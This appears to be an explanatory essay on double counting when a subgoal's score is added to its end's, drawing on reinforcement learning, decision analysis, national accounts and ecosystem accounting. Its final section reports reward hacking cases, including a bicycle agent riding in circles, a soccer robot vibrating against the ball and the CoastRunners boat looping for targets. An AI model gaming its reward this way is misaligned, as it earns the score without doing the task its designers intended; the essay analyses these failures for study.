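# Double counting when subgoals are rewarded alongside the ends they serve

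## What it means to score a subgoal and its end

A subgoal is something an agent aims at on the way to something else. A student sits an exam to get a degree, and a chess player takes a bishop because that makes a win more likely. Steps like these are worth taking, so anyone who compares plans, or trains a machine to carry them out, will eventually want to score them.

Double counting occurs when a subgoal's score is added to the same total as the score for its end. The win already has a score. If the captured bishop also gets one because it helps to win, part of the win is counted twice. The distinction between what is good for its own sake and what is good for the sake of something else goes back to Greek philosophy. The most exact vocabulary for it comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most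 reward. In that setting, double counting can change what the program does as well as distort the total.

### Ends and means

An end (also called a terminal goal or terminal value) is something a person or an agent values for its own sake. A means is something they value because it helps bring about an end, and a subgoal is a means they aim at along the way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes a simple way to tell an end from a subgoal, which is to keep asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs be satisfied, and that may be good because it brings them pleasure. We can then ask what is good about pleasure. Eventually the only answer left is that something just is good. That thing is the end, and everything before it in the chain is good derivatively. In 1903 the philosopher G. E.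 Moore proposed a different test, which is to imagine the thing existing entirely alone and ask whether its existence would still be good. A key would fail this test because there would be no locks for it to open.

In scoring, an end is whatever the scorekeeper counts as good without further reason. It doesn't have to be morally good, though philosophers usually have moral goodness in mind here. The encyclopedia's example is a villain's health, which may be good for him but morally bad.

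In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes means as things people want only for their consequences. For example, someone who wants chocolate puts the car keys in their pocket to drive to the supermarket, then takes them out again after hearing that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate. The keys haven't changed, but the person no longer has a reason to carry them.

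Yudkowsky also gives a numerical example, in which someone's sister has pneumonia. Her survival has a utility of 1 and her death a utility of 0. She survives with probability 0.9 if she is given penicillin and 0.3 if she isn't. An action's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability, so giving the drug has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. Giving penicillin is much the better action, even though penicillin has no utility of its own. Its value comes entirely from its effect on her chance of survival, and would vanish if penicillin turned out to cause pneumonia, even though nobody's ends had changed. Yudkowsky treats utility, which outcomes have, and expected utility, which actions have, as different types of quantity. Both are real numbers, but that doesn't make them interchangeable, any more than it does wind speeds and temperatures.

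A person's choice alone may not show whether they value something as an end or as a means. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine an AI assistant that learns what Alice likes from her choices, and she chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables more, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. She may also eat them for both enjoyment and health, since something can be an end and a means at once.

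### Reward and value

Reinforcement learning has separate words for the two kinds of worth. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes the standard set-up. An agent in some state (a description of everything about the situation that is relevant to what can happen next) takes an action and lands in a new state, sometimes partly by chance. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state. At each step the agent also receives a reward, a single number. The designer uses rewards to specify the ends, so whatever matters for its own sake should earn a reward when it happens.

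The agent's task is to collect a high return. The return is the sum of rewards from some moment onward, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor, gamma (γ), once for every step of delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Gamma (γ) lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the agent counts only the next reward, and at 1 a reward counts the same however late it comes. In between, the agent has a reason to reach rewards sooner. In Murphy's example, the final reward is 1 and gamma is 0.99, so an agent that reaches it in 15 steps gets a discounted reward of 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps gets 0.84. A gamma below 1 also keeps the sum of rewards finite when the task has no last step, if the rewards are bounded. Gamma can also be interpreted as a chance of 1 − γ that the task ends at the next step.

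The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward. It depends on the policy, because what comes next depends on what the agent does. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. Unless stated otherwise, "value" means the value under an optimal policy.

Values in neighbouring states hang together. The value of a state is the reward for the best available action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. This is the Bellman relation, and in symbols it is one line:

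V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ E V(s′) ]

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over the possible next states. The second term makes double counting possible because the value of a state already includes later rewards.

Murphy illustrates this with a small example. Three squares lie in a row with an exit at either end. Entering one particular exit earns a reward of 1, and nothing else earns a reward. With gamma at 0.9, the square next to the rewarding exit has a value of 1, the middle square 0.9 and the far square 0.81. These values all come from the single reward at the exit, discounted once for each extra step needed to reach it. An agent that knows the values can move towards the higher ones without needing a reward along the way.

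### The key and the door

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to an open door with a reward of 12 behind it. The right path leads to a key and then to a locked door, which the key opens, with a reward of 10 behind it. The agent cannot turn back after choosing a path. For simplicity, let gamma be 1.

The Bellman relation works backwards from the doors. An agent that holds the key can open the locked door and collect 10, so holding the key has a value of 10. Picking up the key earns nothing in itself, so going right is worth 0 + 10 = 10. Going left is worth 12, so the agent correctly goes left.

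The key's value of 10 is real, but all of it comes from what is in the room behind the locked door. If the room were empty, the key's value would be 0.

Now a designer notices that the key is worth 10 and, wanting the agent to appreciate this, adds a reward of 10 for picking it up. The totals become:

| Route | For the key | Behind the door | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked door, no reward for the key | 0 | 10 | 10 |
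| Locked door, key rewarded | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Open door | none | 12 | 12 |

The agent goes right because 20 is more than 12. It gets the 10 behind the locked door and passes up the 12.

Double counting is scoring a means for its contribution to an end that the same total already scores. In reinforcement learning, this means adding to a subgoal's reward something its value already includes. Write r for what the key is worth in itself (here 0) and L for what it leads to (here 10). Picking up the key is then worth r + L. If a designer adds some fraction w of L to the key's reward, the total becomes r + (1 + w)L, so the end counts 1 + w times. In the example w is 1, so the 10 counts twice. The open door is worth only 2 more than the key, so any added reward above 2, a fifth of the key's value, would send the agent the wrong way.

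The definition has two conditions. First, the end must already have a score. If nobody had scored what lies behind the locked door, and the key's 10 stood in for it, that route would total 10 and nothing would be counted twice. (This would still be a poor arrangement, because the agent would have no reason to open the door.) Second, the key's score must be for its contribution to the end. If the key were gold and the designer valued it at 3 for its own sake, going right would total 13 and actually be the better choice.

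It is also fine to rate the key at 10 while making a plan, since values are used to compare options, such as one way worth 10 and another worth 12. The mistake is to count that value as a reward, because it is then added to the reward it was derived from.

Marklund and colleagues have a graded version of this mistake, which they call the conflation of reward and value. Let r be the true reward, a number for every state, and V the value that follows from it. A substitute reward conflates the two if, apart from a change of scale or a constant added throughout, it equals

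(1 − β)r + βV

for some β above 0 and up to 1. They call β the degree of conflation. At β = 1 the substitute simply is the value function, and a small β means a reward that is nearly right but leans towards states with good prospects. Their agents run forever without discounting, so their V adds up how far rewards exceed or fall short of the long-run average. The definition also mixes value into every state, where the designer at the fork tampered with one. They concede that real cases will seldom fit the formula exactly. Still, the mechanism is the one at work in the key: a state can come to earn a reward of its own because of what it leads to.

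### Two failures, and the question they leave

Double counting can do harm in two ways which call for different repairs.

One possible result of double counting is a wrong ranking. The agent collects each reward once but still picks the worse route, because that route's total includes padding. At the fork, it ends up with 2 less than it could have had. A wrong ranking requires options that exclude one another and padding that falls on them unequally. If both routes ran past the same key, the padding would raise both totals equally and leave the ranking unchanged. If the agent could turn back with the key, its best total would be 22, and it would fetch a key it had no use for before walking through the open door. Even when both conditions hold, the ranking can be right. With 25 behind the open door, the padded total of 20 would still be lower, and the agent would choose correctly despite the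 incorrect sum.

The other failure is repeated collection. If the agent can put the key down and pick it up again, earning 10 each time, three pickups bring in 30, more than either route, and it may never open a door. This is possible because the agent can return to the rewarded state. According to *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (2021), many practical tasks reward one-way subgoals, which the agent can visit only once per episode (one run of the task from start to finish). One-way subgoals prevent repeated collection but don't correct the ranking, since the key at the fork was rewarded only once and the agent still chose the wrong route.

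Rewarding the key can help an agent that doesn't yet know the values of its options. The agent at the fork went left because somebody had already worked out those values. A learner that starts out ignorant has to find them by experience, and Murphy points out that in many problems the reward is zero for almost all states and actions, so the agent gets feedback only on the rare occasions when it succeeds. Such an agent could wander for a very long time before it first carried the key to the right door. If it is also rewarded for getting the key, it learns much sooner that it is making progress. Adding rewards like this to guide a learner towards the intended behaviour is called reward shaping.

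A program that learns its rewards from people's choices, as Alice's assistant does, can come to reward the key without anyone deciding that it should, because a person who keeps reaching for keys can look just like a person who likes keys.

People who hold different views on this agree that the key is useful and on what it leads to. They disagree about what score the key, or any item that serves a scored end, should get once the room behind the door has its 10.

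## How counting a means as an end inflates a total

Double counting can also happen without a learning agent, when someone compares plans once, on paper, by listing what is good about each plan and adding up the scores. Whether the inflated total leads to a wrong decision depends on what else is on the list.

### Why the values along a chain have no sum

Suppose that reaching the 10 behind the locked door takes three steps: finding the key, carrying it to the door and turning it in the lock. Each step is necessary, and the three together are enough. Finding the key has a value of 10, as at the fork. The agent would also lose the 10 if it dropped the key on the way or failed to turn it, so carrying and turning each have a value of 10 too. Adding these three values to the 10 behind the door gives 40, though the agent can get at most 10 from the whole chain.

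All four numbers are correct. A step's value is what the agent would lose if only that step failed. An agent that skipped all three steps would still lose only 10, because they all lead to the same 10. The values of separate ends do add up. If two rooms held 10 each, an agent that reached both would have 20, and emptying one room wouldn't affect the other.

The total of 40 also depends on how someone describes the plan. If they split finding the key into two steps, taking it off its hook and putting it in a pocket, the total rises to 50. In general, a chain of n necessary steps to an end worth 10 sums to 10(n + 1), so dividing the same plan into more steps raises its total.

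### When the inflation changes the choice

An inflated total does not change a ranking when there is only one end and the means is proportional to it. Suppose a person compares two daily routines only by their effect on health. Routine A scores 5 for health and routine B scores 3. Exercise matters to this person only because it improves health, and its score equals the health score in both routines. Counting both doubles the totals to 10 and 6, and A still ranks first.

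The doubled totals mislead once the person weighs health against another end that hasn't been doubled, such as avoiding effort. If following B took an effort that the person rates as a loss of 4, B wouldn't be worth it, because its health benefit is only 3. With exercise counted as well, B scores 6 and seems worth the effort.

The same thing can reverse a choice between two options. Suppose the person cares about health and leisure equally and has to choose between routines C and D:

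| Option | Health | Leisure | Total | Exercise | Total with exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 15 |
| D | 6 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 16 |

C is the better routine by 11 to 10. Once exercise has a score of its own, D wins by 16 to 15, though neither routine has changed. The person has in effect decided that a point of health is worth two points of leisure, without considering whether it is.

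### Effective weights

A little algebra shows how far the balance shifts. Let H be an option's health and L its leisure, and let a and b be the weights the person means to give them. The intended total is aH + bL. Now the person adds a means M with weight w. If M rises by c points for every point of health, it can be written as M = k + cH, where k is the same for every option. Substituting this into the new total gives

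aH + bL + w(k + cH) = (a + wc)H + bL + wk

The last term, wk, raises every option equally, so it can't affect the ranking. The number that matters is the one in front of H, a + wc. This is the effective weight of health, which equals its intended weight plus the weight of the means multiplied by the rate at which health and the means move together.

In the table a, w and c are all 1, so health has an effective weight of 2. D is ahead by 2 on health and C by 3 on leisure, so D wins if a point of health counts for more than one and a half points of leisure. A weight on exercise of just over a half would therefore have been enough to make D win.

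If several means serve the same end, each adds its own w times c to the end's effective weight. If the end and three means each have a weight of 1, and each means moves one for one with the end, the end's effective weight is 4. The chain's total of 40 comes from the same arithmetic.

The formula assumes that the means follows the end exactly. Usually some of the means does nothing for the end, as when some exercise does nothing for health, but it still adds to the total. The total can then rank options wrongly even when there is only one end. A routine that scores 5 for health and 4 for exercise totals 9, while one that scores 4 for health and 6 for exercise totals 10, so the less healthy routine ranks higher. The key at the fork caused the same problem, since only one route received its score.

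The inflation can be hard to see in formal analysis. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, which the British Government Analysis Function published in 2024, describes the usual method for comparing options with several objectives. Each option gets a score on each criterion, typically from 0 to 100, and its overall value is the weighted sum of those scores. The weights add up to 1, so the overall value can't go above 100, no matter how many criteria overlap.

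The distortion is still there. If health and leisure each have a weight of one half, C gets 5.5 and D gets 5. If the person adds exercise and gives all three criteria a weight of one third, C gets 5 and D gets about 5.3. These totals look ordinary, but health, counted both directly and through exercise, now has two thirds of the weight.

An evaluator could correct for this by giving health and exercise a quarter each and leaving leisure at a half, which brings back the 5.5 and the 5. So overlapping items do no harm if their weights are low enough, but people don't reliably make this adjustment. *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, by Marttunen, Haag and colleagues, cites experiments on the splitting bias. When an evaluator splits one objective into two, the parts can end up with more combined weight than the original objective had, although the list contains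 no new information.

Marttunen and colleagues suggest looking for overlaps by checking which objectives rise and fall together across the options. A strong positive correlation may mean that one objective is a means to another, as when sending less phosphorus into a lake also reduces its algae. It may also mean that two objectives are nearly the same, or that they only share a cause. For example, a badly maintained sewer can both break down and contaminate the groundwater, and a city could reasonably want to avoid each for its own sake. A correlation can therefore suggest double counting, but it can't establish it.

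Marttunen and colleagues also observe that when two objectives are strongly correlated, how an evaluator divides weight between them makes little difference to the result. This is true of health and exercise, since moving weight from one to the other does not change how C and D compare. The choice between C and D depends on the combined weight of health and exercise relative to leisure, and adding exercise to the list increased that combined weight.

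### Fundamental and means objectives

Decision analysts try to prevent double counting before anyone assigns a score. Ralph Keeney's *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992) divides objectives into means and ends, and calls the ends that matter for a particular decision its fundamental objectives. To sort a list of objectives, the analyst keeps asking why the decision-maker cares about each one. An official planning for floods might want good public communication so that people evacuate in time, and timely evacuation because it saves lives. Saving lives is the fundamental objective, so the analyst scores only that. Communication and evacuation go into a separate diagram of means, which helps the official think of new options.

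Breaking an objective into parts is different from listing the means to it. Saving lives could be divided into saving children's lives and saving adults' lives, and the two scores could be added without double counting because no life falls under both. The Government Analysis Function makes the same distinction for a fictional training centre. "Maximise training capacity" may have indoor and outdoor capacity under it, since these are places where the objective applies. It shouldn't have "maximise number of trainers" under it, because hiring trainers is only one of several ways to increase capacity. An option that increased capacity just as much in another way would miss out on those points.

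In *Value-Focused Thinking*, the same objective can be an end in one decision and a means in another. A flood-warning office might sensibly judge its own plans by how quickly people evacuate. If the national agency then added the office's evacuation score to its own score for lives saved, it would count some of those lives twice, although neither evaluation was wrong on its own.

A means sometimes matters for more than one reason. Keeney gives the example of an environmental agency that wants to help a bear population and could score each plan on both the number of bears and the area of good bear habitat. If habitat matters only because bears live in it, and some plans help the bears directly, the agency should score only the number of bears. If the same land also supports birds, smaller animals and plants that the agency cares about, it can score habitat too, but only for its value to those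 other species. Whoever sets that score has to ignore what the land does for bears, which is hard when everyone involved is focused on them.

*Multi-criteria analysis*, a 2009 manual for British officials, has a test for whether two criteria count the same thing twice. A drug company is ranking new compounds by their commercial value and by the unmet medical need they would address. Scoring both seems to count the same thing twice, since a serious and widespread disease means both great need and a large market. The test is to imagine two compounds that are alike in every way, including cost and earnings, except that one meets a greater medical need. If the company has no preference between them, need mattered only as a source of income and shouldn't have its own score. If the company prefers the one that meets the greater need, it values meeting that need apart from the money.

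The manual concludes that nobody can identify double counting objectively, without knowing what the organisation values. This seems right, and it also limits what the formula for effective weights can tell us. The formula shows how much extra weight an end receives from a correlated criterion. It can't show whether that extra weight is a mistake, because the drug company with a preference really does have a second reason to favour treatments for serious diseases. (Philosophers disagree about how such overlapping reasons combine.)

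According to *Multi-criteria analysis*, public decisions are especially prone to double counting because officials like to show how a policy affects different parts of the population, which makes it easy to list the same benefit under several headings. Appraisals of transport schemes, for example, sometimes list both the number of accidents prevented and the money saved by preventing them. The manual allows a table to show both, since readers may find each informative, but anyone using the table to choose a scheme must first remove one.

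### Intermediate goods and value added

Economists face the same problem when they measure a country's output. A farmer sells wheat to a mill, the mill sells flour to a baker, and the baker sells bread to a customer. Te Ara, the Encyclopedia of New Zealand, uses this chain to explain why gross domestic product (GDP) counts only the final sale in it. The price of the bread already covers the flour, and the price of the flour already covers the wheat. Wheat and flour are intermediate goods here, meaning that a business uses them up in making something else.

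In a textbook example from Macmillan's *Calculating GDP*, a mining company sells ore for $4,200 to a steelmaker, which sells steel for $9,000 to a carmaker, which sells a car for $21,500. The three sales total $34,700, but the economy has produced only a car worth $21,500. The larger figure includes the ore three times, once in each sale, and the steelmaker's own contribution of $4,800 twice.

Leaving out the intermediate sales is one way to get the right answer. The other is to give every producer credit, but only for what it adds. A producer's value added is the value of its sales minus the value of the goods and services it bought from other producers. Assuming that the mining company buys nothing, the stages come to

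4,200 + (9,000 − 4,200) + (21,500 − 9,000) = 21,500

Each intermediate price is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels and only the price of the car is left. A similar cancellation makes it possible to reward a learning agent for progress using differences of potentials.

A Statistics Canada example applies the method to wheat, flour and bread in a slightly more realistic economy, where farms buy imported seed and fertilizer, and some of the wheat and flour never reaches a bakery:

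| | Farming | Milling | Baking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 150 | 165 | 200 | 515 |
| Bought from other producers | 15 | 100 | 130 | 245 |
| Value added | 135 | 65 | 70 | 270 |

The value added at each stage, which is what remains for wages and profits, sums to 270, a little over half of total output. Adding up final purchases and subtracting imports gives the same result. Households buy 200 of bread and 35 of flour, and foreign customers buy 50 of wheat, which makes 285. Subtracting the 15 of imported seed and fertilizer, which the country didn't produce, leaves 270.

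Total output has the same defect as the chain's sum, which grew with the number of steps. If the mill and the bakery merged, the 130 of flour passing between them would no longer be a sale, and total output would fall from 515 to 385 even though people would eat as much bread as before. Value added would stay at 270, because it doesn't depend on how many firms share the work.

Flour in this economy is an intermediate good when a bakery buys it and a final good when a household does. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong makes the same point with a bottle of wine, which belongs in GDP if a consumer buys it from a shop. If a restaurant buys the bottle to serve with its meals, the price of the meal already includes it. So statisticians have to find out what the buyer does with each purchase rather than rely on a permanent list of intermediate goods. Keeney's analyst similarly has to ask why someone wants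 each thing on a list.

Calculating value added requires a price at every stage to measure how much of the final value had built up by that point. Finding, carrying and turning the key have no such prices. Any way of dividing the 10 among the three steps would avoid double counting, and the fact that all three are necessary gives no reason to prefer one division to another.

### What to count in nature

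Many of the things people get from nature have no prices, and economists have had to work out which of them to count. Boyd and Banzhaf (2007), in *What are ecosystem services?*, propose counting only final services, which they define as components of nature that people directly enjoy, consume or use. Clean drinking water is a final service, while the soils and plants that purify it are intermediate. Adding their value to the value of the water would count it twice, like adding the price of the steel to the price of the car.

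By this standard, much of what ecologists list as services shouldn't go into the total. Boyd and Banzhaf go through an influential list by the ecologist Gretchen Daily, which includes water purification, nutrient cycling and seed dispersal. They classify these as processes whose value is already included in the value of the clean water, fish and plants that result. They acknowledge that Daily never meant her list to be a set of accounts, and they argue that the processes can be valuable without being counted. Leaving them out also saves effort, since it is usually easier to count the fish in a lake than to measure everything that keeps them alive.

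As with flour, whether a natural feature counts as intermediate or final depends on how it is used. The chemical quality of lake water is intermediate for someone fishing for bass, because its effect shows up in the number of bass, but final for a household that drinks the water. A wetland is a final service where it protects houses from floods but an intermediate one where it filters drinking water.

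Whether to count a contribution also depends on what the total is meant to measure. Boyd and Banzhaf distinguish a "green GDP", which adds nature's unpriced services to ordinary GDP, from an index of everything that nature contributes. Nature's contribution to commercial crops belongs in the index, but adding it to green GDP would count it twice, because the price of the food already includes it.

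The major classifications of ecosystem services disagree about which services are intermediate and which are final. According to *Ecologically Intermediate and Economically Final*, the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a multinational survey of the state of the world's ecosystems, has four groups of services, one of which ("supporting" services) is intermediate to the other three. The Economics of Ecosystems and Biodiversity, another framework, also has four groups but treats all of them as final. Adding up the values of the Millennium Assessment's four groups would count some benefits twice.

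IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, defines double counting of services as mistakenly including the same service more than once in an economic analysis. This definition is too narrow to cover the usual case. An analysis that lists both water purification and clean water includes each item only once but counts the same value twice, so a check for duplicate names won't find the error.

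### When a means may stand in for its end

Scoring a means can still make sense when nobody can measure the end. Boyd and Banzhaf accept that measuring how much pollen reaches each crop is impractical, and suggest that the number of bees nearby could stand in for it. National statisticians already estimate banking services partly from the number of cash machines, and legal services from the hours that lawyers bill. None of these methods counts anything twice, because the end has no score of its own.

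The formula for effective weights shows how to set the stand-in's weight. If health has no score, its intended weight a drops out of the formula, and its effective weight is wc. The evaluator should choose w so that wc equals the weight health should have. Suppose health cannot be measured and exercise rises by 2 points for each point of health, so that C scores 8 for exercise and D scores 12. With a weight of one half, exercise contributes 4 to C and 6 to D. Adding leisure gives 11 and 10, the same totals that measuring health directly would have given.

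If the evaluator uses two stand-ins for the same end, they have to share the end's weight. Scoring both the number of bees and the number of hives at full weight would count pollination twice, even though pollination isn't on the list. If someone later finds a way to measure the end directly, that measure's score has to replace the stand-ins' scores.

How well a stand-in measures an end depends on how closely the two are connected. Boyd and Banzhaf accept a stock such as bees or fish as a measure of the service it provides so long as the two are proportional. Hours billed are a weaker measure of legal services, because a slow lawyer bills more hours for the same work. The connection also has to hold for every option being compared. If all of the environmental agency's plans work by preserving habitat, the agency can score them by hectares preserved and leave out the bears. If one plan works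 by keeping people away from the bears, scoring by hectares gives it no credit for the bears it saves.

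## Why an agent goes in circles when subgoals are rewarded

When we score options on paper, double counting inflates a total by a fixed amount. Counting exercise, for example, raised routine D's total from 10 to 16. But an agent that acts over time can keep raising its total, as the imaginary agent did by repeatedly putting down the key and picking it up again. Researchers have reported real programs doing much the same thing since at least 1998.

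### The bicycle, the soccer robot and the boat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. They used Sarsa, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the return expected from each action in each situation. They counted balancing as learned once the agent stayed up for 1,000 seconds. Riding to the goal was harder because the agent had to steer while it balanced. The goal was 1,000 metres away, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024). An agent steering more or less at random would hardly ever reach it.

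In their first experiments they therefore rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for driving away. They reported that the agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides).

Circling earned reward because the bicycle was rewarded for heading towards the goal on half of each lap and not penalised for heading away from it on the other half. Suppose, for simplicity, that the reward had been one point for every metre gained towards the goal. On each lap of a circle with a radius of 50 metres, the agent would earn about 100 points while approaching the goal and lose none while moving away. Ten laps would earn as much as riding the whole way to the goal, and the agent could keep circling to earn more.

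Some later accounts change where the bicycle circles. *ELLA* (2021), which describes a method for training agents to follow instructions, says the bicycle circled the goal, and Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, say it earned reward for moving near the goal. Those versions suggest that the agent got close to the goal and stayed there. The original agent didn't need to get close, because wherever it circled, it was heading toward the goal for half of each lap.

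The soccer robot's designers rewarded it for touching the ball, a sensible step toward scoring. It learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate, touching it over and over. Forbes and colleagues report this second-hand, crediting Ng, Harada and Russell's *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), which traces well-known "bugs" of this kind to bonuses that aren't differences of potentials. The robot is a good illustration, but an anecdote without figures doesn't show how often such things happen.

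The boat is the best known of the three examples. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a video game that most people would think is about finishing a boat race quickly. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its average score was still 20 per cent higher than human players', and higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

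DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, which would make the boat a case of double counting if finishing also earned points. According to OpenAI, only the targets earned points, so those points look more like a stand-in for an end that nobody had measured. This difference matters for the arithmetic in the previous sections, but a repeatable subgoal can trap an agent in a loop whether its reward is added to the end's score or replaces it.

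Since those three older cases, the plain version of the problem has turned up in rewards for exploration, which is a means to finding something worth having. Forbes and colleagues describe experiments from 2018 in which an agent earned reward for going where it was bad at predicting what would happen next. The experimenters put a screen showing random images in a simulated maze, and the agent stayed to watch it because the images never became predictable, so the reward never ran out. A version of the problem came up in 2023, when a programmer used a similar bonus to train an agent to play Pokémon.

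Well-documented loops from 2025 or 2026 are harder to find. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour in machine learning, most of them first-hand. It returns to CoastRunners and also mentions agents that exploited their opponents' regenerating shields. Agents can repeatedly exploit a shield that grows back, just as they can a target that reappears. But the collection mixes old and new episodes, so its publication date doesn't show when those agents learned to do this.

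### A chain of four states

Klassen illustrates the problem with a small example, a chain of four states with a goal at the end. The agent can step forward or back. Each step gives a reward of −1, except the step from the fourth state to the goal, which gives 100 and ends the run. An agent that goes straight from the first state to the goal receives −1, −1, −1 and 100, a total of 97. Wandering back and forth only loses it 1 per step, so the agent does best by going straight to the goal.

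To help the agent learn faster, a designer now adds a bonus of 3 for each of the three earlier forward steps. Each of those steps then nets 2, and a step back still loses 1. The direct route's total rises to 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. But a step forward and a step back together now net 1, and the agent can repeat them.

Without discounting, the sum of those 1s has no limit. With discounting we can put a number on it. A lap between the first two states is worth 2 − γ when it begins, because the backward step comes one step later. The next lap begins two steps later still, so it counts for γ² as much. Repeating the lap for ever is therefore worth

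(2 − γ) + γ²(2 − γ) + γ⁴(2 − γ) + … = (2 − γ) / (1 − γ²)

Going straight to the goal is worth

2 + 2γ + 2γ² + 100γ³

The two compare like this:

| Gamma | Looping for ever | Going to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 78 |
| 0.99 | 51 | 103 |
| 0.999 | 501 | 106 |
| 0.9999 | 5,001 | 106 |

At a gamma of 0.99, the agent goes to the goal. It collects 6 in bonuses on the way in addition to the 100 for the goal, before discounting, and the bonuses do no harm. At a gamma of 0.999, the loop is worth nearly five times as much as the goal. The agent switches from the goal to the loop at a gamma of about 0.995.

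The patient agent's best plan is to walk forward to the fourth state, collecting all three bonuses, and from then on to step back and forth between the third and fourth states rather than between the first two. Anyone watching the first three moves would think that the bonuses were working. But the agent then stays within two steps of the goal without ever reaching it. From the fourth state, one more step forward would bring in 100, while turning back loses 1 and leads to a loop worth about 500, for a total of about 499.

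### Why patience makes it worse

A more patient agent, meaning one that gives more weight to future rewards, is less likely to reach the goal here, because it can collect the goal's reward only once but can keep collecting subgoal rewards indefinitely by going in circles.

The goal is only four steps away, so discounting barely reduces its reward of 100. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases that reward's value at the start from about 97 to about 99.7, and it can never exceed 100. The loop gives a reward of 1 every two steps, an average of 0.5 per step. An agent with discount factor γ in effect counts rewards over roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. The loop is therefore worth about 50 at 0.99 and 500 at 0.999, close to the exact figures in the table.

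Treating discounting as a chance that the run ends at each step gives the same result. When gamma is 0.99, that chance is one in a hundred, so the agent has good reason to collect the reward of 100 while it can. When gamma is 0.999, the chance is one in a thousand, and the agent has much less reason to hurry.

Raising gamma is the obvious fix when an agent neglects an end because it's far away, but it also raises the value of every loop that yields a net reward, including loops the designer hasn't noticed.

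### The general condition

Nothing above depends on there being four states. Take any loop that an agent can go round as often as it likes. Let k be the number of steps in a lap, and let C be the sum of the rewards on one lap, costs included. Write C(γ) for the same sum with each reward discounted from the start of the lap. Going round for ever is worth

C(γ) / (1 − γᵏ)

As gamma approaches 1, the top of this fraction approaches C and the bottom approaches 0, so if C is above zero, the value grows without bound. A goal that gives one reward and ends the run is worth at most a finite amount G, even as gamma approaches 1. So a loop whose rewards sum to more than zero is worth more than the goal, however large G is, if gamma is close enough to 1. When outcomes are random, the same holds for the average sum per lap.

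The problem remains if the goal's reward is larger, but gamma has to be higher before the agent prefers the loop. If the goal in the chain gave a reward of 1,000, going there would be worth about 1,003 at a gamma of 0.999, compared with 501 for the loop. At 0.9999, the loop is worth 5,001 and the goal only 1,006. Making the bonus smaller also only raises this threshold, as long as each lap still yields a net gain. With a bonus of 2.1, a lap nets 0.1, and the agent has to be about ten times as patient before it prefers the loop.

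At a bonus of exactly 2, something does change. A forward step nets 1, a backward step costs 1, and the lap sums to zero. Repeating it for ever is worth 1/(1 + γ), or about a half, however patient the agent is. So the line between safe and unsafe runs through zero, and the size of the goal has no say in where it falls. (One way to get every loop onto the safe side is to charge for backward steps what the bonus pays for forward ones, which is the idea behind rewarding progress.)

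The condition also assumes that the agent can go on for ever. Suppose instead that the run lasts at most 1,000 steps, with no discounting, and that the agent knows how many are left. The direct route takes 4 steps and earns 106. That leaves 996 steps, enough for 498 laps that earn 1 each. With this deadline the agent does eventually finish, but it earns the most, 604, by doing all the laps first and reaching the goal on the last step.

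Limiting how often the agent can receive a bonus is more direct. *ELLA* gives its agent a bonus for completing a relevant low-level instruction and, citing the bicycle example, does so at most once per instruction in each episode. With a cap like this, every lap of the chain after the first would lose 2. The cap wouldn't fix a wrong ranking, so *ELLA* also subtracts the bonuses at the end of a successful run, which then has the same return as it would have had without them.

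### Standing still, and ends that come round again

The shortest loop is a single step in which the agent stays in the same state. If a state gives a reward at every step the agent spends there, the agent can keep accumulating reward by staying, as long as the reward for each step is above zero.

An agent can go in circles when its designer rewards it at every step for having reached a subgoal, rather than only for reaching it. *ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that work through a series of images and have to establish one piece of evidence after another. It compares two ways of rewarding these subgoals. A cumulative reward counts everything established so far at every step, so in a ten-step run, an agent that reached a subgoal at the third step and kept it would earn the reward for it eight times. The paper's own reward counts only changes in what has been established,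 so the agent earns the reward for that subgoal once, and losing it and then regaining it earns nothing overall.

Agents trained on changes fully completed 3.2 percentage points more of the 500 test episodes. This modest gap doesn't mean that the other agents were idling. Chen and colleagues give every run a fixed budget of actions, which limits what an agent can gain by lingering, and a cumulative reward at least favours reaching each subgoal early. Still, the comparison suggests that repeatedly rewarding the same achievement can hurt performance even where nobody sees an agent going in circles.

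So far we have assumed that the end is rewarded only once. Many real ends recur, as when a delivery robot finishes one delivery and starts the next. The route through the end is then a loop too, and making the agent more patient favours neither this loop nor the one around the subgoal. The choice between them depends on the average reward per step.

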